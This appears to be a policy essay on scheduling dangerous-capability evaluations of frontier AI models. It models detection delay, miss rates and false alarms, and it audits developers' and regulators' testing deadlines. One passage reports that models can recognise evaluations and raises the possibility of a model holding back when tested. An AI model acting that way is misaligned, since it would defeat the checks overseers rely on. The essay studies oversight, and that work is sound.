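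Fine-tuning also requires examples to train on, as Barnett and Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute point out in a 2024 paper, *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*. Evaluators can supply examples of known security flaws, but not of kinds of attack that no human has discovered.

Measures of training dynamics give the shortest warnings. In Howe's small language models, an internal change preceded the capability by about 15 per cent of the training run. If the same proportion held for a four-month run, W would be 18 days. That may be long enough to pause training and test a saved copy of the model, but it is too short to build safeguards that take three months.

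None of these results gives a value of q or W for a dangerous capability in a frontier model. The OpenAI dates come closest, but they cover only two steps in one field.

### Precursors that do not come first

All these indicators assume that a measurable precursor appears before the dangerous capability. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Declare and Justify* that developers cannot currently justify this assumption. They accept that some sequences are predictable. For example, a model will probably learn basic programming before it can write complicated code with a hidden back door. But there is no general method for determining which capabilities come first or for predicting how much compute separates a precursor from the dangerous capability. The two may also appear together because they have a common cause.

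In their other paper, Barnett and Thiergart distinguish two ways such warnings fail. In the first, the precursor appears, but the danger follows before the next check. More frequent checks solve this problem if W is longer than the response time. In the second, the danger appears without any earlier precursor, so more frequent checks don't help and the developer has to rely on backstop rounds.

An indicator can jump quickly. In a test called CyberSecEval 2, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5 per cent of a set of buffer-overflow flaws, a common type of memory error. Project Naptime gave the same model better scaffolding, the software through which a model uses tools and works through a task, and the model exploited 71 per cent of the flaws on the first attempt and all of them when it had several attempts. An indicator based on the old method would have stayed at 5 per cent until the new scaffolding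 arrived, so there would have been no warning if the scaffolding had also brought out a dangerous skill.

The objection is weaker when the precursor is a necessary step in the dangerous task. For example, a model that cannot find a security flaw cannot exploit one that nobody has told it about. But a model may learn the necessary step at the same time as the rest of the task, so W has no guaranteed minimum. Barnett and Thiergart add that an AI system acting on its own might reach the same result without the skill evaluators chose to test.

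Anthropic tried to build a minimum warning time into its first Responsible Scaling Policy with a buffer of sixfold growth in effective compute. If effective compute grows 9× a year, a sixfold increase takes 9.8 months, so a developer that needs four months to respond could run checks up to 5.8 months apart. At 81× a year, the same increase takes 4.9 months, and the checks would have to be less than a month apart.

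These intervals are only as reliable as the buffer. In an October 2024 entry in the policy's public log, Anthropic (2026) admitted that it had not explicitly designed its evaluations in one domain to establish the sixfold buffer. It could not predict the buffer confidently with its techniques, so it had relied on observation and rough estimates. It judged the risk minimal at the time because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but accepted that it might need quantitative predictions later.

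### When indicators help despite the uncertainty

A developer who relies on an indicator has to estimate q and W, which are also unknown, instead of the hazard. This can be an improvement because q and W are easier to study. The developer has no past cases of the dangerous capability, but its models have gained many harmless skills. It can go back through saved models and measure how long before each skill appeared the indicator crossed its alarm level.

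Such a record has to be long. By the same reasoning as the rule of three, the developer needs 29 timely warnings without a failure to show with 95 per cent confidence that q is at least 0.9. Five in a row show only that it is at least 0.55. These figures assume that the cases are independent, which they may not be if one new model gains a dozen skills at once. The developer must also assume that dangerous skills develop in the same way as harmless ones.

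The exchange is most useful when even the shortest plausible W leaves time for a check and a full response. Computer security is a promising field for it because developers can grade hacking tasks by difficulty and score them quickly. If a new prompting technique could bring out the capability overnight, W is close to zero, and the developer should schedule full rounds as if it had no indicator.

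A developer who cannot defend a minimum value of q can still use an indicator without lengthening the interval between full rounds. With rounds every two months and a hazard of 0.01, the expected loss from delay is equivalent to the cost of half a round each month. An indicator that catches half of all cases in time halves this loss, so it is worth using if it costs less than a quarter of a round each month, including false alarms. If it catches nothing, the developer loses only what it spent on the indicator.

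## Evaluations that can miss the capability

A backstop round ends the detection delay only if it finds the capability. The basic inspection model assumes that it always does. Let β be the probability that a round finds a capability the model already has, and suppose for now that rounds succeed or fail independently of each other. (Some reliability papers use β for the probability of a miss instead.)

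On average, the capability appears half an interval before the next round. The developer needs 1/β rounds on average to find it, and each round after the first adds a full interval. The mean delay is therefore

τ/2 + τ(1/β − 1) = τ(1/β − 1/2)

and the monthly cost is c/τ + λdτ(1/β − 1/2). Setting the derivative to zero gives the best interval:

τ = √(2cβ/(λd(2 − β)))

With β = 1, this is the square-root rule. With β = 0.5, the factor β/(2 − β) is one third, whose square root is 0.58, so the best interval is 42 per cent shorter than with β = 1. The table uses the running example (c = 1, d = 50) with a hazard of 0.01 a month.

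| Chance that a round finds the capability, β | Best interval (months) | Monthly cost at the best interval | Monthly cost with rounds every two months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | 1.8 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 0.7 | 1.5 | 1.36 | 1.43 |
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.73 | 2.00 |
| 0.3 | 0.8 | 2.38 | 3.33 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 4.36 | 10.00 |

Testing more often recovers only a little of the loss. At β = 0.5, the shorter interval lowers the monthly cost from 2.00 to 1.73, while a perfect test would lower it to 1.00.

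A developer who doesn't know β faces a wider range of possible costs. If β is between 0.3 and 0.9 and the hazard is between 0.001 and 0.1, the interval that minimises relative regret falls from 2.0 to 1.2 months, and the cost can reach 2.4 times the minimum instead of 1.7 times. The minimax interval falls from 19 to 8 days.

A developer can also meet a hard limit on delay only with some probability. To have a 95 per cent chance of finding a capability within two months of its appearance, a developer with β = 0.5 needs to run five rounds in that time, one every 12 days. With β = 0.9, two rounds are enough.

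### Frequency against quality

The same specialists run the rounds and improve the tests, so a developer who tests more often may have worse tests. Quarterly rounds with β = 0.5 have a mean delay of 4.5 months, while half-yearly rounds with β = 0.9 have a mean delay of 3.7 months. If a capability appears just after a round, the chance that it is still undetected a year later is 6 per cent with the quarterly rounds and 1 per cent with the half-yearly ones.

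This advantage depends on how often the quarterly rounds miss an existing capability. The half-yearly rounds need a β above 0.8 to beat quarterly rounds with β = 0.5. If the quarterly rounds find more than two thirds of existing capabilities, even perfect half-yearly rounds have a longer mean delay.

A developer can also compare kinds of round by overall cost. If each kind is run at its own best interval, the one with the lower value of c(2 − β)/β costs less overall. A round with β = 0.9 is therefore worth up to 2.45 times the price of a round with β = 0.5. This comparison doesn't depend on the hazard or the severity d, so a developer who knows nothing about the hazard can still decide how thorough its rounds should be.

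The developer can also hold a round every three months, alternating between quick (β = 0.5) and thorough (β = 0.9) rounds, which gives a mean delay of 2.6 months. Compared with the thorough rounds alone, the two quick rounds a year cost 0.17 a month and save 0.53 a month at a hazard of 0.01. At a hazard of 0.001 they save only 0.05 a month, so they are not worth holding.

### Anthropic's late evaluation

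In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it has since rewritten. The policy called for evaluations every three months, and Anthropic had finished its most recent set three days late. It said the extra days let its teams refine their elicitation, the work of bringing out what a model can do, and led to better evaluations. It extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work.

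The episode shows that a fixed deadline can conflict with test quality in practice. It is weak evidence that three months was too short, because the teams needed three more days and the new policy gave them about 90. Doubling the interval shortens the mean delay only if the quarterly rounds would have missed at least a third of existing capabilities and the half-yearly rounds miss far fewer. Anthropic's review doesn't estimate either miss rate or compare rushed and unhurried tests of the same model.

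Anthropic also admitted that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, including chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to reason step by step, and best-of-N, which lets the model try several times and keeps the best attempt. The company thought the risk of substantial under-elicitation was low and began tracking such gaps. Best-of-N takes extra computation, but chain-of-thought prompting takes little more than an added instruction, so a checklist might have helped as much as a longer interval.

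### Misses that repeat

Chipoyera assumes in his model that inspection results are independent, but this is often wrong for AI evaluations. As with indicator checks, a method that fails to bring out a capability once will probably fail again. For example, repeating the original CyberSecEval 2 test on GPT-4 Turbo every week would not have revealed the skill that Project Naptime's scaffolding brought out.

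Suppose a method can never bring out 40 per cent of dangerous capabilities and finds each of the others with a probability of 5/6 per round. Its average β is 0.5, the same as for a method whose misses are independent, but from the second round onward the two methods differ in how likely they are to have missed a capability every time. The last column shows the results if the developer alternates between two such methods with unrelated blind spots.

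| Rounds held since the capability appeared | Still undetected, independent misses | Still undetected, one method with a blind spot | Still undetected, two methods in turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 42% | 25% |
| 4 | 6% | 40% | 17% |
| 8 | 0.4% | 40% | 16% |

A blind spot lengthens the best interval, whereas independent misses shorten it. No number of rounds will find the hidden 40 per cent, so the developer should set the interval based on the other 60 per cent. At a hazard of 0.01, the best interval is 2.2 months. A developer who wrongly treated the misses as independent would test every 1.2 months and spend almost twice as much on rounds.

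Some of that money would be better spent on new methods, which the square-root rule can also schedule. If a new method costs as much as five rounds and reveals everything the previous one could not, the developer should introduce one about every seven months. If each new method reveals only half of what was hidden, the interval is about four months. Bérenguer and Zequeira studied a similar problem in reliability engineering, comparing inspection policies for equipment with three types of failure, one of which only a perfect inspection can detect.

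A developer can put a rough upper limit on β by testing a saved model with a new method. If the new method finds ten skills and the old one had found six of them, the old method's β was at most about 0.6, and lower if both methods missed other skills.

### How much evaluations miss

None of the elicitation studies described here estimates β for a dangerous capability in a frontier model, but several show how much a result can depend on the method. In *CyberGym-E2E* (2026), a test of AI agents on computer-security work, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on 11.0 per cent of tasks with a budget of $5 per task and 19.2 per cent with $10. An evaluation using only the smaller budget would therefore have understated the success rate at $10 by more than two fifths.

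The problem may grow as models improve. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models usually reached higher scores at large budgets, solving harder tasks and solving them more reliably. A test with a fixed budget can therefore understate each generation by more than the last, so that β falls even though the developer has changed nothing. The same study compared one long attempt with several short ones with the same total budget. Splitting the budget helped least on tasks where the model uses tools in a persistent environment, so repeating a short test may be a poor substitute for running a longer one.

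Larger token budgets don't always help. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes a model that ran out of tokens on about 81 per cent of the tasks it failed in Cybench, a set of hacking exercises. Substantially raising its limit made a negligible difference. When a model runs out of tokens, evaluators have a reason to try a higher limit, but they cannot assume that the model was about to succeed.

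Small weaknesses in a test can add up. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) calculate that if each of nine features of the set-up, such as tools or reasoning settings, brings out 90 per cent of what it could, the test as a whole brings out only 39 per cent. They note that this treats the nine as independent, which real features are not. In their audit of academic papers, only 21.2 per cent of the full texts on reasoning models stated whether reasoning was switched on. Readers of a paper that omits this cannot judge how much its tests might have missed.

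A model may also do worse on a test because it recognises the test. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, showed 12 models records of evaluations and of ordinary use, and asked them which were which. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model scored highest in each of the three closed-source families. The researchers measured only whether models can recognise a test when asked, not whether they act on it.

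Evidence on that second step is less worrying so far. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Knecht and colleagues found that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not their output mentions being tested. But a model that did hold back whenever it recognised a test would do so in every round, so instead of more frequent tests, the developer would need more realistic ones or a way to change the model's internal state. Recognition can also leave a round without a result. The same paper mentions an outside evaluator who declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

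### False alarms

A round can also report a capability that the model doesn't have, perhaps because the answers to the test were in its training data. If this happens with probability α and each false alarm costs f, a round effectively costs c + αf while the capability is absent. The best interval becomes

τ = √(2(c + αf)β/(λd(2 − β)))

False alarms therefore lengthen the interval between evaluations, while independent misses shorten it. *A two-phase inspection policy with imperfect testing* (Berrade, 2011) includes both in one cost model, and in its numerical examples a false alarm costs 50 times as much as an inspection. At that ratio, a false-alarm rate of 2 per cent doubles the effective cost of a round and lengthens the interval by 41 per cent.

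The probability that a positive result is genuine depends on the hazard, so a developer who doesn't know the hazard can't tell how seriously to take an alarm. Suppose a developer tests every two months with β = 0.9 and a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent, and all earlier rounds were negative. A positive result is then genuine about 2 per cent of the time at a hazard of 0.001, 17 per cent at 0.01 and 70 per cent at 0.1.

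The usual remedy is a second test. *Optimal Inspection and Replacement Policies with Age-Dependent Failures and Fallible Tests* (Parmigiani, 1993) compares replacing a machine as soon as one test reports a failure with running a more accurate check first. A developer pays for the check only after a positive result, and the check lowers f if it costs less than withdrawing a safe model. The developer can limit the harm from waiting by restricting access to the model until the check is complete.

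Chipoyera varied both kinds of error and found that expected profit was lowest when failed and working machines were equally likely to fail the inspection. Such an inspection gives the owner no information about the machine's condition. An AI evaluation that is as likely to flag a safe model as a dangerous one is equally useless, even if its β is high.

Errors in the tests don't make the exact interval more important. Raz modelled a system with fallible inspections and found that the cost changed little when the interval moved away from its optimum. A wrong value of β can be much more harmful, particularly if the developer believes its misses are independent.

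### Rounds that take weeks

A thorough round takes longer, which offsets part of its advantage because, as under a hard limit on delay, the length of the round adds to the time a capability goes undetected. Suppose the quick quarterly rounds take half a month and the thorough half-yearly ones a month and a half. The mean delay rises from 4.5 to 5.0 months for the quarterly rounds and from 3.7 to 5.2 months for the half-yearly ones, so the quarterly rounds are slightly better. The thorough rounds remain better only if they take no more than about 25 days longer than the quick ones. Reporting serious findings as soon as they appear, before the round is complete, would preserve more of their advantage.

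Parmigiani's *Optimal Scheduling of Fallible Inspections* (1996) gives an exact solution for tests that are both fallible and lengthy, given any known distribution of emergence times. It balances the cost of inspections against the cost of undetected failure. When the distribution is unknown, Leung's minimax schedules also cover fallible and lengthy tests.

The length of a round also affects when to start it. Chipoyera shows that if a failure is equally likely at any time and the owner can inspect only once, the midpoint of the inspection should fall halfway through the period. A developer planning one six-week round between two annual ones should therefore start it three weeks before the middle of the year.

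## Checking the schedules that developers and regulators have adopted

Outsiders rarely see how often a developer tests its models, but they can read the schedule it has promised to follow. Six questions show how long a dangerous capability could go undetected under that schedule:

1. Which clock does the schedule use: calendar time, effective compute, or an event such as a release?
2. What is the longest possible gap between tests, in months and in growth of effective compute?
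3. What starts an extra round?
4. Is there a backstop evaluation?
5. Does a deadline apply to the test, or only to a report about it?
6. What follows if the developer misses a date?

An auditor can calculate the longest delay that a schedule allows between a capability's emergence and its detection. The auditor assumes that the capability appears just after a test, works out how long the rules allow before the next test that could detect it, and adds the time the developer needs to finish that round. A promise to test "regularly" sets no limit on this delay, however often the developer tests in practice.

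The auditor must also note which version of a policy applies. Anthropic put five versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy into force between 24 February and 8 July 2026, so a six-month cycle may begin under one version and end under another.

### Anthropic's testing deadlines

Anthropic at first required a full assessment each time effective compute grew fourfold, and at least every three months. In October 2024 it kept the fourfold rule but extended the time limit to six months so that its teams could test more thoroughly.

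The square-root rule can be used to check that reason. The best interval doubles if a round costs four times as much, or if the hazard is a quarter as high. If more careful work also raises the chance of finding an existing capability from 0.5 to 0.9, the best interval doubles when a round costs only 1.6 times as much. Doubling the interval is therefore easy to justify if the longer cycle made the rounds much better, but Anthropic did not show that it did.

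Version 2.2, in force from May 2025, shows how the combined rule worked in detail. Anthropic first made a preliminary check of whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to undergo a comprehensive assessment. Either of two conditions was enough:

- a fourfold gain in effective compute, judged by automated tests in fields relevant to the risks
- six months of accumulated fine-tuning and other ways of bringing out capabilities, counted in calendar time because Anthropic had no metric for their effect

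If a model met neither condition, it needed no further testing. If it met one, Anthropic aimed to finish a comprehensive assessment and reach a decision within about a month.

A capability that appeared just after one assessment could therefore go unreported for about seven months. At growth of 9× a year, effective compute would grow 3.6-fold in that time. At 81× a year, the fourfold trigger would come first, and the results would arrive after 4.8 months and 5.8-fold growth. These limits were not firm, because Anthropic promised to make the preliminary check "routinely" without giving an interval, and it only aimed to finish the assessment within a month.

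Two other provisions could shorten the gap. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, could order a comprehensive assessment at any time. If a model was just below a danger threshold, the officer could also limit further training to less than fourfold growth until stronger safeguards were in place. This is sensible, since a developer that knows it is close to the threshold has good reason to test again sooner. Evaluators also had to forecast informally how much further training and better elicitation might improve the results before the next round.

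### Anthropic's reporting deadlines

The February 2026 rewrite replaced this system. Under version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. The report covers every publicly available model and any internal model that Anthropic has determined could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than models in earlier reports. At a minimum, these internal models include those Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

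Anthropic must also publish a separate analysis when it publicly releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed in public. If it determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of the kinds just described, it must publish a separate analysis within 30 days of that determination.

These rules set no interval between tests. Each Risk Report has to include evaluation results for every model it covers, so a new model within its scope needs its own results. But Anthropic could republish old results for an unchanged model, even if users have since found prompts or tools that make it more dangerous. Version 2.2 had a six-month limit to address this risk.

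A reporting rule limits the gap between tests only if it limits the age of the results. If reports appear at most P months apart and rest on tests at most A months old, the longest gap between tests is P + A. Version 3.4 sets P at six months. It also requires each report to describe Anthropic's models and actions as they stood on a date no more than 30 days before publication, but that date does not limit how old the tests may be. If Anthropic applied the same 30-day limit to its tests, the longest gap would be about seven months, as under version 2.2. Quarterly reports with tests at most two weeks old would reduce it to three and a half months.

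The new rules also have no compute milestone. If effective compute grows 81-fold a year, it grows 13-fold in seven months, compared with the 5.8-fold limit under the old rule. Releasing a "significantly" more capable model still triggers an analysis, but the rules no longer define that trigger with a number that an auditor could check.

The wording does prevent a developer from evading the requirement by making several small improvements and arguing that none was significant. Anthropic has to compare each model with those whose risks it has already analysed in public, so small steps since the last analysis add up. For example, five successive improvements that each multiplied effective compute by 1.5 would together multiply it by 7.6.

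A more basic weakness of the 30-day deadline for internal models is that it starts only when Anthropic determines that a model poses significantly greater risks. That determination requires evidence about the model, so a capability that nobody has looked for does not trigger the deadline. Anthropic has acknowledged a related problem in a filing for its planned share sale. According to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, which cites TechCrunch, the company said it had not always immediately noticed when the development of its models sped up significantly, and that it might fail to notice in time again.

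A developer may also have a reason to delay such a finding. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, report Anthropic's argument that its old policy created this incentive, because declaring that a model had reached a threshold could force the company to adopt very costly safeguards or even pause. Under version 3.4, the immediate consequence is a published analysis, which is much less burdensome, so the incentive to delay should be weaker.

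### The August 2026 report

Anthropic published an early test of the new system in August 2026, about six months after its initial Risk Report. By then it had built two unreleased successors to its Claude Mythos 5 model. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) describes heavy internal use of the more capable one, Model 2, to write software and automate engineering. A schedule tied only to public releases would have left out Model 2, but Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes it and has a section on a review process before internal deployment.

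A review before internal use is better than a report within 30 days because it comes before anyone relies on the model. It would be an even stronger safeguard if the policy's timing rules required it. Anthropic says one limitation of its analysis is that relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale. A calendar rule for reports gives little protection against such a change.

The August report also shows that a report can appear on time and still be wrong. Constantin (2026) writes in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that the company's bioweapon classifiers, which screen conversations for dangerous content, had been off for 11 months in its exchanges with contractors. Anthropic downgraded its February verdict as a result. The problem was a failed safeguard rather than a hidden capability, but either can go unnoticed if nobody checks, and publishing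 two reports six months apart does not guarantee that anyone does.

An outsider can count the months between two Risk Reports, but can see the dates of internal tests only if the developer publishes them. Adding the date of each model's latest full round of tests to the reports would take almost no effort and would let outsiders check the interval between rounds as well as the interval between reports.

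If Anthropic misses a date, the consequences are mostly internal. Staff can report a suspected breach anonymously, and the company must investigate and give its board quarterly updates. It must promptly notify the board of a confirmed breach that poses a material safety risk, but it doesn't have to tell the public. About once a year, an outside reviewer checks whether Anthropic followed the main procedures, but not whether its conclusions were right. The company can also change the deadline. After finishing a round of evaluations three days late in 2024, it disclosed the lapse and lengthened the interval between rounds.

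### Microsoft's indicator check

Microsoft repeats its assessments at least every six months and has a fixed compute trigger of 10^26 FLOP (floating-point operations).

The compute trigger determines which models Microsoft has to assess, but not how far apart the assessments are. Once a developer's models are all above 10^26 FLOP, further growth never triggers another round, whereas a fourfold rule keeps triggering new rounds at any scale. A fixed threshold in raw compute also does not account for better algorithms.

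The six-month date is more useful, but it applies to an assessment of leading indicators, and deeper testing follows only if the indicators warrant it. Microsoft therefore has no date for a full round of testing if the indicators show no warning signs. A dangerous capability that emerges without warning signs could go undetected indefinitely. Even when there are warning signs, checks six months apart and a four-month response are safe only if the signs appear at least ten months before the capability becomes dangerous.

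A monthly indicator check with a full round every six months would close both gaps.

### What the scores measure

SaferAI, an organisation that rates companies' risk management, compared the safety policies of 12 developers in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. One of its 65 criteria is evaluation frequency. Only Anthropic's policy, as it stood before the February 2026 rewrite, specified both a fixed time interval and a change in compute, and it received full marks.

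Naver, a South Korean internet company, received 90 per cent for a rule requiring evaluations every three months or at every sixfold increase in performance. Microsoft received 75 per cent, and two smaller developers, G42 and Magic, received 50 per cent each. Google DeepMind received 10 per cent. OpenAI, Meta, Amazon, xAI, Nvidia and Cohere received zero.

A higher score from SaferAI does not mean a shorter gap between evaluations. Naver scored below Anthropic although its longest interval was three months, half of Anthropic's. Naver's other trigger, a sixfold increase in performance, adds little. If performance grew in proportion to effective compute, it would increase sixfold within three months only if effective compute grew by more than about 1,300× a year. SaferAI acknowledges that it assesses whether commitments are present rather than their quality, and that companies may do more or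 less than they have written down.

The overall scores are even less informative about timing. Multiplying the published weights gives evaluation frequency only 1.25 per cent of the total. OpenAI scored zero for frequency but still came second overall, with 33 per cent against 34 per cent for Anthropic, which scored 100 per cent for frequency.

The value of a testing schedule also depends on the quality of the tests. The same review scored each company's justification that its methods would bring out the capabilities a determined attacker could. OpenAI, whose policy sets no regular test dates, had the highest score, 90 per cent. Naver, which does set regular dates, scored zero, so its policy gives no assurance that the tests would find anything. Only Microsoft, with 75 per cent on both criteria, and Anthropic's old policy, with 75 per cent for methods and 100 for frequency, did well on both.

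OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all have procedures for deciding whether to deploy a model, so a launch gives them an occasion to test. Between launches, a policy that sets no testing interval does not require them to retest a model already in use. An internal model that never launches may also go untested. The low scores show only that an outsider cannot calculate the longest possible gap between tests from these companies' commitments, not that the companies rarely test.

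METR has also compared developers' policies, though SaferAI says that work describes their common elements without scoring them. Such a comparison can show which policies mention timing, but an auditor still has to work out the longest gap between evaluations that each one allows.

### Deadlines in law

Companies' policies have become part of the law. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including risks from internal use. In the European Union, developers can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which requires a similar framework. Williams and Freund note that company policies were also a foundation for New York's RAISE Act.

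The timing requirements in these laws mostly apply to reports. Williams and Freund describe SB 53 as mandating quarterly reports on catastrophic risk. As enacted in 2025, the law requires a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule, possibly longer, that the developer sets. The law sets no deadline for the tests behind the summary.

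The EU Code, as published in July 2025, calls for updated reports on a developer's most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. It also calls for lighter evaluations between full assessments, at trigger points based on time, compute, stage of development or similar measures. These provisions come closer to a testing schedule than anything in SB 53, but each developer sets its own trigger points, so an auditor has to find them in each company's framework.

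New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. This deadline is much shorter, but it starts only once something has gone wrong, so a dangerous capability that nobody has noticed or used does not trigger it.

Penalties tied to a company's own framework can also discourage precise promises. Under SB 53, a developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its framework, though SaferAI considers it legally unclear what counts as a violation. Unless the law sets a minimum frequency, a developer that promises a full round every three months takes on more legal risk than one that promises to test "as appropriate," because the vaguer promise can almost never be broken.

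Anthropic keeps a Frontier Compliance Framework for its statutory obligations, separate from its voluntary policy, so an auditor has to read both. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger thezvi relays the critic Nathan Calvin's charge that the compliance framework contains no binding provisions on internal deployment. If Calvin is right, the reporting dates for internal models rest mainly on the voluntary policy, and missing one might have no legal consequence.

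### The findings side by side

The table applies the six questions to these schedules. The growth figures are based on the assumptions that effective compute grows 9× or 81× a year and that each developer keeps to its dates.

| Question | Anthropic, version 2.2 (2025) | Anthropic, version 3.4 (2026) | Microsoft | OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta | SB 53 and the EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
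| Clock | Effective compute and calendar | Calendar and new models | Calendar and a fixed compute level | No regular interval | Calendar |
| Longest gap | About 7 months, including the round | About 7 months between model change and report; no limit between tests | 6 months between indicator checks; no limit between full rounds | No limit | 3 months (SB 53, adjustable) or 6 months (EU) between reports; no limit between full rounds |
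| Growth within the stated months, at 9× and 81× a year | 3.6× and 5.8× | 3.6× and 13× | 3× and 9× | No limit | 1.7× and 3× (SB 53); 3× and 9× (EU) |
| What starts extra work | Fourfold growth, or the responsible officer | A model with significantly greater capability or risk | A leading indicator | A decision to deploy | The developer's own trigger points (EU) |
| Full-round backstop | Yes, at 6 months | No | No | No | No |
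| What the deadline binds | The test | The report | The indicator check | Nothing between launches | The report |
| After a missed date | Notice to the board if the risk is material; yearly outside review | Investigation, board updates and yearly outside review | Internal audit, with unclear scope | No date to miss | Fines in California for breaking the company's own framework |

Only Anthropic's old policy, no longer in force, had a backstop requiring a full round of evaluations. Version 3.4 of the policy would not earn full marks under SaferAI's criterion because it sets neither a testing interval nor a compute milestone.

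G42 promises internal reports with detailed evaluation results at least every six months, and yearly external audits of whether it has followed its framework. An outside auditor with access to the test dates could confirm whether G42 ran its evaluations on schedule, which the public can't check.

### Arguments for flexible timing

Companies have reasonable grounds to avoid rigid dates. Anthropic argues that specific methods become outdated as research advances. It allowed the 30-day margin in Risk Reports so that staff would not have to add very recent changes at short notice. It also wants the reports to be more thorough than the documents that accompany each release. In 2024, Anthropic concluded from its first year under the policy that it needed more flexibility and a better process for tracking compliance.

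Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about the rewrite, mainly because Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause. They became more positive after studying it, partly because the Risk Reports cover internal models and explain the reasons for decisions to proceed. They think it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain promises it won't fulfil. But they object that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact, and that independent review is required only in narrow circumstances.

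There is some outside scrutiny. According to one of thezvi's headings, METR questioned the methodology of a Risk Report but agreed that the risk is low. A reviewer who doubts the methodology has more reason to ask when the developer last ran the tests.

SaferAI takes this objection further, finding that companies keep discretion at important decision points and that some have weakened their commitments without a clear justification. It concludes that current policies are more useful for helping companies learn than for letting outsiders hold them to account. Anthropic's changelog is an exception to part of this criticism because it records what changed and usually why, although explaining the removal of a deadline doesn't restore it.

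Much of the dispute disappears if a policy sets the schedule separately from the test methods. A developer can promise a full round every three months and remain free to replace every test in it. It can also allow itself short delays if it announces them publicly. In the running example, with a hazard of 0.01 a month, finishing every quarterly round three days late raises the loss by only about 0.01 a month. Doubling the interval to six months raises it by 0.58 a month if the tests are equally good.

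Better tests may justify a longer interval between evaluations. A developer can support this claim by publishing a comparison of the old and new methods and the cost of a round. The auditor can then check whether the improvement is large enough to make up for the longer interval.
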